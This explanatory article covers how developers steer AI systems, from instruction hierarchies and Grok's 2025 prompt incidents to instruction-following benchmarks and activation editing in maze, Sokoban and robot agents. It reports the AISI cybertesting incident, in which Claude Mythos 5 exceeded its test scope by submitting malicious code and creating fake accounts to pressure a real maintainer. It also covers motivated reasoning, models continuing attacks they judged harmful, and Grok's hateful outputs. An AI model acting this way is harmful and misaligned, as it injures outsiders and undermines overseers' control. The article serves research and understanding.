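A deployed model can receive instructions from the developer that trained it, the operator that builds a product on it, and the user. Developers publish rules about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* summarises an earlier version, which put OpenAI's own platform rules first, then the operator's instructions (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), then the user's.

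OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries. Within them, and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

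In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models with a similar order of Anthropic, then operators, then users, though the ranking isn't strict. The constitution compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer, so Claude should follow an odd instruction if there could be a legitimate business reason for it. But an operator may not use Claude against the users it is serving.

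Suppose a cleaning company rents out the vacuuming robot. The company's system prompt could forbid the robot to enter any bedroom, and the family couldn't override that by typing a message. The ranking helps less when the visitor tells the robot that the baby is at her grandmother's. The visitor and the family are both users, so their messages have the same rank unless the company has put the nursery rule in the system prompt or told the robot whose messages take priority.

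### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. The Guardian reported that Grok told users its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real.

A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, but xAI confirmed part of Grok's. The next day, the company wrote on X that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The remarks stopped within about a day. xAI did not name the person responsible.

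The change had bypassed xAI's normal review of prompt edits. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In another incident, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon. In its apology on 12 July, xAI traced the behaviour to an update made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code upstream of the bot. The update had added old, discarded instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours.

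xAI tested the old instructions and blamed three of them. One told Grok that it tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of these mentions Hitler. According to xAI, they led Grok to put being engaging above its other values, and so to reinforce whatever hateful views were already in a thread. The company removed the code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

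This is the company's own explanation, and there was another possible cause. The Verge had reported that xAI added a line to the published prompt on 6 July telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July too. Nobody outside the company could compare the two versions on the live system.

In both cases, a few sentences quickly changed the behaviour of a system used by millions of people, and removing them changed it back without retraining. But the effects went well beyond the sentences' apparent subject. The May instruction was about one political topic but affected answers about sport, and the July instructions were about tone but changed the content of answers. The safeguards xAI announced in May mostly addressed people editing the prompt. In July, the unwanted text came from the program that assembles the prompt,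 so a review of the published file might not have revealed it.

### How many instructions a model can follow

A real system prompt may contain dozens or hundreds of rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple test called IFScale. The model must write a business report that includes a list of given words, such as "customer" and "revenue", and a program counts how many appear. The researchers tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them.

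According to Kutomanov's review of the work, reasoning models such as o3 were almost flawless up to some number of instructions and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke the later ones on the list noticeably more often than the earlier ones. At the highest numbers this bias disappeared, because models were dropping instructions from all parts of the list.

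Those numbers are now out of date. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first reran three of the original models and got similar curves. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half by 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 about half by 5,000. Beyond 5,000, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

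Including a word is about the easiest instruction to follow, so Arize goes too far in concluding that developers can now write very long files of instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed single instructions of different kinds. It succeeded 98% of the time with words to include, 87% with a set number of paragraphs, 73% with a set number of sentences and 62% with an exact number of characters. If these failures are independent, GPT-4o would follow the first three instructions together only 62% of the time (0.98 × 0.87 × 0.73).

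Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules covered required and forbidden words, word counts, paragraph counts, and exact opening and closing text. Once there were 80 rules, almost every answer from every model broke at least one, whether the rules were written as bullet points, plain text, prose or a table.

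A model that follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time will follow all of them in only 1.7% of its answers. At 99% per rule, the figure rises to 45%. Whether this matters depends on which rules the model misses, since an operator can tolerate a missed rule about headings but not one about the nursery.

Measured performance also depends on how researchers check the answers. Kutomanov notes that when models received ten instructions at once in the *When Instructions Multiply* experiments, a language model acting as judge passed 66% of the answers, while a program passed 21%. Kutomanov's own test removes most of these complications. It gives GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replace one word with another, so a program can check every replacement. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many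 when every word in the text needed replacing. The load therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are.

### Conflicting instructions and long conversations

Those tests contain no conflicting instructions. *IHEval* (2025) tested conflicts between instructions of different rank, and every model did much worse than it had without a conflict. The best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used very simple conflicts, such as a system prompt that asks for capitals and a user who asks for lower case. Six leading models of the time did not reliably favour the system prompt. They tended to prefer certain kinds of instruction whether the system prompt or the user gave them, and they responded better to social cues, such as a mention of the writer's authority or expertise, than to the official system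 and user labels.

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5 mini further on conflicts of this kind, and its average score across 16 tests rose from 84% to 94%. That fits the idea that the system prompt's authority comes from training. Even without a conflict, putting rules in the system prompt doesn't always help. When Eliav moved 160 rules there from the user's message, two models followed them better, two followed them worse and one did about the same.

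Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on, which researchers call drift. Kutomanov reviews several measurements. In MMMT-IF (2024), users added requirements about the form of the answers over 20 turns, and the share that models fulfilled fell from 81% to 64%. The number of requirements rose with the number of turns, so either could explain the decline. SEQUOR (2026) included a condition in which the model had to follow only one constraint for 50 turns, and accuracy still fell by more than 11%. With several constraints at once, it fell by more than 38%. Replacing a constraint partway through restored accuracy to its original level, but it then declined faster. A language model scored the answers in SEQUOR, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

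Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input is a simple partial remedy. In MMMT-IF, this raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average. So the models could mostly do what the users wanted, and part of the difficulty was finding the requirements among everything else. An operator's software can add such a reminder at every turn. For the vacuuming robot, that would mean repeating the nursery rule after each day's cleaning log instead of stating it only once at the top.

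### A fact that the model could state but did not act on

Agents on long tasks can also run out of context. When this happens, software asks the model to summarise its work so far and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. The agent retains a fact it learned earlier only if the summary includes it. After one of its own tests went wrong, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used such summaries to study how injected facts affect an agent's actions.

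In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well models could hack by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

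The instructions had not ruled this out. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training. The tasks were also set up incorrectly and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards less conventional methods. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the model noted in its reasoning that GitHub was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

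That suggests the model may have been mistaken about a fact and would have stopped if it had known better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, they had it summarise its work. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary, while another program without internet access invented the results of its actions. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

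The clarifications did not change the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued in every run even with all 16 in place. But when the researchers stopped at the same point and asked the model about the attack, it took about four clarifications on average before it more often than not called the attack harmful and out of scope. The model could therefore draw the right conclusion from the information, but it did not use that conclusion when choosing what to do next.

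An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is still alarming when the order is explicit. The order was in a summary of the model's own work, where orders don't usually appear. It might have worked better in the system prompt, but Järviniemi and colleagues did not report that test.

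Facts and orders probably have different effects here because a fact requires more steps from the model. To act on "the maintainer is a real person", the model has to assess whether its plan would hurt that person, conclude that it would, and give up its only promising route to the goal. The order "Do not attack" makes all of these steps unnecessary. A direct question prompts the first step, but nothing does so during the task, and models often skipped it. Across the models tested, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

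Järviniemi and colleagues also found that when Mythos 5 did reason about the maintainer, its mistakes all favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting this view. The most common was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, though many human developers have one. Another was that a responsible test would never involve attacking a stranger, so this person could not be a stranger. The model thus used its knowledge that such attacks are wrong to conclude that this one was fine. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data and their evidence is indirect.

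Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents. Testers had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it did. A false statement in the context can therefore keep influencing a model when it is convenient for the task, while 16 true but inconvenient ones have no effect on the model's actions.

Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replays often continued attacks that they described as harmful when asked. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected a test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) still showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

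Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 new simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back, when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
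| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last row offers only limited reassurance, since a model that stops because of obstacles may continue when there are none. The rate for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model correctly concluded in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were invented. Newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of its runs. The improvement could come from better values, better detection of tests or both.

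AISI responded by tightening the security and monitoring of its test environments, so that they prevent harm however a model behaves. A rule outside the model that blocks connections to real websites works whether or not the model believes the people there are real.

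## Maze, puzzle and robot agents redirected by editing their activations

Mythos 5 had the relevant facts in its context but did not act on them. An engineer can bypass some of the reasoning between a fact and an action by editing activations closer to the decision. The method also works on agents that can't read. Many of the clearest experiments use small agents that play simple games, because anyone watching can see where the agent is heading and whether an edit has redirected it.

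### A mouse that went to the wrong place

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. They took the agent, already trained, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Di Langosco and colleagues (2022). Its policy is a network of 3.5 million weights that receives a picture of the maze and has no memory. The network's 15 convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in the picture, so their activations roughly keep the layout of the maze. In training, the mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right.

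When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still found its way through the maze competently, but it sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead of the cheese. Di Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when it was near the top-right corner, only a few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because walls can make a nearby square a long walk away, and the choices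 of an agent that only maximised its reward would generally depend on the number of steps.

### The channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers. When the researchers moved the cheese around the maze, a patch of positive values moved with it in eleven of the channels.

Channel activations can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so Mini and colleagues tested their effect by overwriting the eleven channels, while the network processed one maze, with their values from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should often change the mouse's choice. Over 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11%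 of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was not. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information.

The difference was smaller when the researchers averaged over every square of 30 mazes. Action probabilities then changed by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it elsewhere. For eleven other randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. The position of the cheese probably makes little difference on most squares, since a corridor offers only one sensible way forward.

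### Moving the target with one number

The researchers then tried to choose where the mouse went. They set a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to +5.5. They had picked this value by hand on one maze. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited position. Sometimes it ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

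To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze and targeted each square in turn. Every square has exactly one direct path from the start, with actions a₀ to a_{t−1} in states s₀ to s_{t−1}, and the score for a target is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

For example, a two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36 = 0.6. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

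These are averages per step, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has a 1.3% chance of reaching the target without a wrong move. At 0.695, the chance is 2.6%. The mouse can also arrive after a detour, so it reaches the target more often than this, but a small gain per step compounds over a long path. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

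The edit worked less well the further the target was from the path between the bottom-left corner, where the mouse started, and the top-right corner, partly because the mouse seldom went to those squares anyway. On average, the edit still raised the score above the unedited network's at every distance. The team first described the work in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). In the comments, one researcher guessed that editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to a target in the top left about 50% of the time and in the bottom right about 14% of the time. Nobody had measured these rates, but they give a better idea of how often the method works than the per-step averages do.

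### Subtracting one run of the network from another

The team's first edit had been simpler and did not require anyone to look through channels. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without it. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get what they call the cheese vector:

v = A(maze with cheese, start) − A(maze without cheese, start)

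The blog post gives a toy example with two activations. If they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 1). At every step the mouse takes through the maze, a program subtracts this same vector from the network's activations, and the network then finishes its calculation.

On the starting square, subtracting the difference between the two runs from the run with cheese leaves exactly the run without it, so the network necessarily calculates as if the maze had no cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the same vector is applied to a different picture, and the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to make sense. It usually still worked, and over 100 mazes it greatly reduced the probability that the mouse turned towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector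 was not just damaging the network in general.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. One of the researchers suggested that the vector controls whether the network registers cheese at a particular spot. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, but adding it would do nothing because the network already registers the cheese there. This would also explain why a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. But in a few mazes, subtracting the vector had a different effect from removing the cheese, so the explanation is incomplete.

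Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the corner. They altered a maze so that its paths reached further into the top right, then subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from its activations on the altered one. Adding this vector drew the mouse further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

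### Whether the edit changed a belief or a goal

The blog post described these edits as changes to the network's goals. One reader objected that channel 55 seems to record where the mouse believes the cheese is. On this view, the edit gives the mouse a false belief about the cheese's location, and its goal of reaching the cheese stays the same.

The difference would matter for the vacuuming robot. Suppose an engineer edits its activations so that the nursery registers as clean. The robot would stay out during the baby's nap because it skips clean rooms, but it might also record the nursery as clean and never return to vacuum it. If the edit instead gave the robot the goal of letting the baby sleep, it would still have the floor recorded as dirty and could come back at three o'clock.

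One of the researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simple computations, none of which looks like a motivation by itself. In this view, changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as changing its cheese-seeking. The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that false beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent, because such an agent makes complicated plans and nobody could predict what it would do with a given false belief.

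Most of the evidence fits the reader's interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the vector is tied to one location. When the researchers copied in channel activations from a maze with cheese far from the top-right corner, the mouse ignored that imaginary cheese, as it tends to ignore real cheese in such places. The best evidence against the interpretation is that the eleven channels are not interchangeable. For example, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, which should not happen if the channel simply recorded the cheese's position.

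A better test would use a maze with two kinds of object. If an edit changes the agent's goal, the same edit should make it pursue the second kind wherever that object is moved, whereas an edit to its belief about location would have to change with every move. Another reader proposed using the existing maze and repeating the cheese subtraction at one layer after another. At the first layer, the subtraction erases the cheese from the image. The layer at which it stops working would indicate where the network has finished processing the image and started choosing a move.

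*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) found many channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network that each push the mouse in a particular direction. High values in channel 121 push it up. When the cheese was in the top-right block, as in training, a high value almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. The mouse still went up in 95% of the high-value mazes when the cheese was elsewhere, but this usually did not lead to the cheese. Over 1,000 mazes, editing the channel raised the share in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%.

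This edit seems to have weakened the mouse's habit of going up, which had worked well in training. The edit contains no information about where the cheese is, so it is hard to describe as a false belief. It is also hard to call a new goal.

### An agent with several targets

The mouse has only one kind of object to look for, so its maze can't show whether an edit could make it prefer a different kind. A later experiment used Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. This agent's network was smaller than the mouse's, with five convolutional layers. The same channels responded to the gem and all three keys, but at different strengths.

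The researcher then built a maze with four arms, one object in each and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. With its activations unchanged, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, although at the largest offsets it more often collected nothing.

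Adding the same number everywhere gives the network no location, so this edit comes closer to passing the test for a goal than the edit to channel 55 does. But it may work by creating another false belief, this time about how far the game has progressed. During an ordinary game, strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit, and these values rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising all of them may therefore make the network represent the blue key as already collected. This explanation is less convincing for the red key, which the agent took after a shift in the opposite direction. The researcher also had to find the offsets by trial and error, because there was no way to predict which number would select which object.

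A different edit gave more exact control over the agent's route. Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms sent the agent down the fourth every time. When the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever they contained. This kind of edit would suit the nursery rule, which is about a place. It resembles an action mask applied inside the network.

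### Reading and rewriting a Sokoban agent's plan

The mouse and the Heist agent both react to the current picture, but an agent that thinks several moves ahead also has a plan that can be edited. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent moves around an 8 × 8 board and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent that has no built-in simulator for looking ahead. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory holds 32 activations for every square of the board. The agent plays as if it plans, and it solves more puzzles when made to stand still for a few steps first. The researchers wanted to know whether its activations contained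 an actual plan.

They looked for two concepts in the agent's activations. For each square, the first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. These labels depend on what the agent does later, so nobody can label a square correctly until the game is over. If the activations already contain the labels, they contain something like a plan.

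To read them, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes. A probe has a vector w_k of 32 numbers for each of the five answers k. It multiplies this vector with the activations g at one square to get a score,

l_k = w_k · g

and chooses the answer with the highest score. With five answers and 32 activations, a probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, so it can't do much planning of its own. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. They were far more accurate than probes that received the board itself instead of the activations, which means that the network had worked out most of the answers. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the plan for a square is stored mostly at that square. When the agent had to stand still for five steps at the start, its plan became more accurate.

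The vector that reads an answer can also write it. To make the network represent answer k at a square, the researchers added that answer's vector to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers designed 25 levels for each concept and used reflections and rotations to turn each set into 200. Every level had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The routes were for the agent in one set and for a box in the other. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had followed it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

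As a control, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to about the same length. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five sets of probes.

| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
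| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most cases. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for the trained probes. Some random vectors evidently pushed the agent off the short route. An experiment with only one random vector as a control could therefore have made the trained probes look much better than random or hardly better.

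In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edit changed the agent's whole decoded plan, not just its next move. The agent still tried to put every box on a target, so in this case the edit fairly clearly changed the plan but not the goal.

### What happened when the editing stopped

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another agent with the same type of network and edited it on ordinary difficult levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probes could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

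They found that simply adding the probe's vector was not enough on these levels, so they adjusted the size of the edit each time. If p is the probe's vector for the desired direction and h the activations, the edit is

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) × p / ‖p‖²

Here h · p is the current score for that direction and α is the target score. If the score is 12 and α is 30, the edit raises the score to 30. If the score is already 35, the edit does nothing. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero. Setting α too low had no effect, and setting it too high made the agent move at random.

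| What the edit changed | Worked as intended, on average | At least one of the alternative directions worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The two columns differ for boxes partly because the agent resisted bad moves. For example, it generally did not push a box against a wall if it would later have to get the box away from that wall. In the second column, an edit counts as successful if it could send the box in any of the three directions the agent had not planned.

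If the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually made a better plan and followed that instead, although they could hold it to one plan when two were equally good. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the edited plan did not persist in the network's memory because they edited only the square that the agent or box was on. The activations for the other squares still contained the old plan and contradicted the edit.

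Bush and colleagues edited every square on the short route and kept doing so throughout the level. This, their easier levels and their different definition of success probably explain much of the gap between their 98.8% success rate for the agent's route and the 7.1% here. The comparison also suggests that changing a plan reliably requires changing all of it, for as long as the new plan should last. The agent's recovery is useful for a temporary rule, because the old behaviour returns once the program stops. But if the program crashed during the baby's nap, the robot would soon head back to the nursery.

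Some agents may have no plan or goal that an engineer can edit in this way. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports an attempt to redirect an agent of about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its apparent goals accurately, but so did probes given only the game as input. The surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next in Craftax, so the network may not need to store a goal. Adding vectors from the activation probes to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

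Copying weights worked much better. The researcher fine-tuned versions of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and copied between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original agent. The original agent then did about as well on the new task as the fine-tuned version. This method is training followed by weight editing, not injection, and it works only for goals that someone has already trained an agent to pursue. The probes could have missed a goal that the network represents in a more complicated way, but their result is a reason not to assume that every capable agent has an internal goal that can be changed.

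### Robot models with words inside

In the experiments so far, someone had to find the relevant activations by looking at them, comparing them or training a probe. This step may be quicker for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which developers make by taking a model that already understands pictures and text and training it further to produce robot movements. If the model keeps the concepts it learned from text, an engineer may be able to find its representation of "slow" by looking for the word.

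Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of the network. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum,

FFN(x) = f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + f_m(x) w_m

where each w_i is a fixed vector stored in the weights and f_i(x) is an activation that depends on the input. Each w_i makes some words in the model's vocabulary more probable and others less so. The researchers listed the words that each vector favoured most and grouped vectors with a common theme, such as speed. To steer the robot, they set the activations f_i of one group to a constant and left the others as they were. Finding the groups required no reward, no further training and no trial runs on a robot.

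The models output only movements, so their training did not directly require them to keep representations of concepts. But about the same share of vectors had recognisable themes in samples from one model and from the language model it was built on.

The researchers first tested the method on OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, in ten simulated tasks such as putting objects into containers. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" group switched on than with the "slow" group. Both settings steered the robot, so this figure does not show how much faster than normal either was. It also measures movement, not task completion. With vectors related to "up", the hand's position changed by an average of 0.098 when the researchers edited all layers, 0.086 when they edited only late layers and 0.007 when they edited only early ones.

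They then used π0-FAST, a model with 3 billion weights, to make a physical robot arm put a toy penguin in a basket and, in a second task, put a toy seal on a plate. The model could not do either task on this arm without further training, so they first fine-tuned it with LoRA on recordings of the arm at work. They deliberately varied how high or how fast the arm moved in the recordings, but never mentioned this in the instructions. The claim that the method needs no fine-tuning is therefore true of the steering but not of the whole experiment.

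The "low" group produced the lowest movements and the "slow" group the slowest. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast by default. Randomly chosen vectors also had little effect. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done at each moment. The test therefore shows that the model proposed slower movements, but not that a steered robot would have finished the task slowly and safely. The height result is more convincing because the researchers measured the arm's height during steered runs.

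Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. This is a rare direct comparison between a prompt and an edit, but it used only two tasks and ten runs of each version. The prompt may also have had less effect because none of the fine-tuning instructions connected such words with a way of moving.

Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors chosen by the words associated with them can mix different behaviours, such as moving slowly out of care and moving slowly because the robot is stuck. The same concept can also have a different effect in another model or task. Anyone using the method would have to check what a group does on their own robot, which reduces the advantage of not needing trials.

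### Steering towards success

Doing a task properly is harder to put into words than speed or height, so *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derived its vectors from a robot's own successes and failures. It used π0.5, a newer vision-language-action model, on tasks where the background or the position of objects differed from the model's training. The model often performs worse under such changes, though it may still succeed some of the time.

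For each task, they recorded the activations from up to ten successful and ten failed attempts. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart. In a failed attempt, they labelled a moment as failure only from the point where the robot's hand left the region covered by the successful attempts, since the earlier movements may have been fine. In each layer, they chose the position where the classifier predicted failure best, and edited the activations r at that position:

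r′ = r ± α (‖r‖ / ‖v‖) v

The vector v comes from the classifier. The fraction makes the size of the edit proportional to the activations, so with α = 0.1 the added vector is a tenth as long as r.

Steering raised the average success rate on 15 simulated tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%. Lei and colleagues also report an improvement on a physical robot. Steering also raised the success rate of Cosmos Policy, a different type of model that predicts how the scene will change, from 35.4% to 55.4%.

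The formula has a plus-or-minus sign because Lei and colleagues do not assume that the right edit always moves the activations away from failure. They try one direction and switch if success falls steadily as the edit gets stronger. A classifier's vector can predict failure well without pointing at its cause. Lei and colleagues suggest that the vector may represent a quantity that a task can need more or less of, just as a robot can grip too hard or too gently.

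The method also takes a lot of work to set up for each new task. Choosing α involved testing five strengths with 20 attempts each, so a new task takes at least 100 attempts in addition to those that supplied the activations. The weights stay frozen and the edit adds little time to each movement, but someone has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and the vector is specific to one task. Häon and colleagues' method requires none of this, but it is limited to behaviour that the model's vocabulary can describe.

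Other researchers are trying to avoid the trials. *STAR* (2026) steers the representations from which a robot model produces its actions, without collecting new data or updating the weights. This focus on actions fits the results of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which used probes to recover information about the scene from inside several such models. The probes succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the study traced failures to the later part of the network, which turns this information into movement. If this is generally true, giving such a robot more information about its surroundings would often not help.

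Lei and colleagues chose tasks on which the unsteered model already succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time, partly because the method needs examples of both success and failure. They left out other kinds of change, such as new instructions, where the model almost always failed or had almost no room to improve. Their results are good evidence that steering can make an unreliable skill more dependable, but they do not show that it can give a robot a skill it lacks.

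## Language models steered by an added vector

The maze researchers subtracted a network's activations in one run from those in another and used the difference to draw a mouse towards a corner. The same method also works on language models, which are a better test of it because researchers can compare the vector with prompting for the same behaviour and check whether the text still makes sense.

### How to make and use a steering vector

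A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the list and adds them to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, each list has 1,600 numbers. The list that leaves the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

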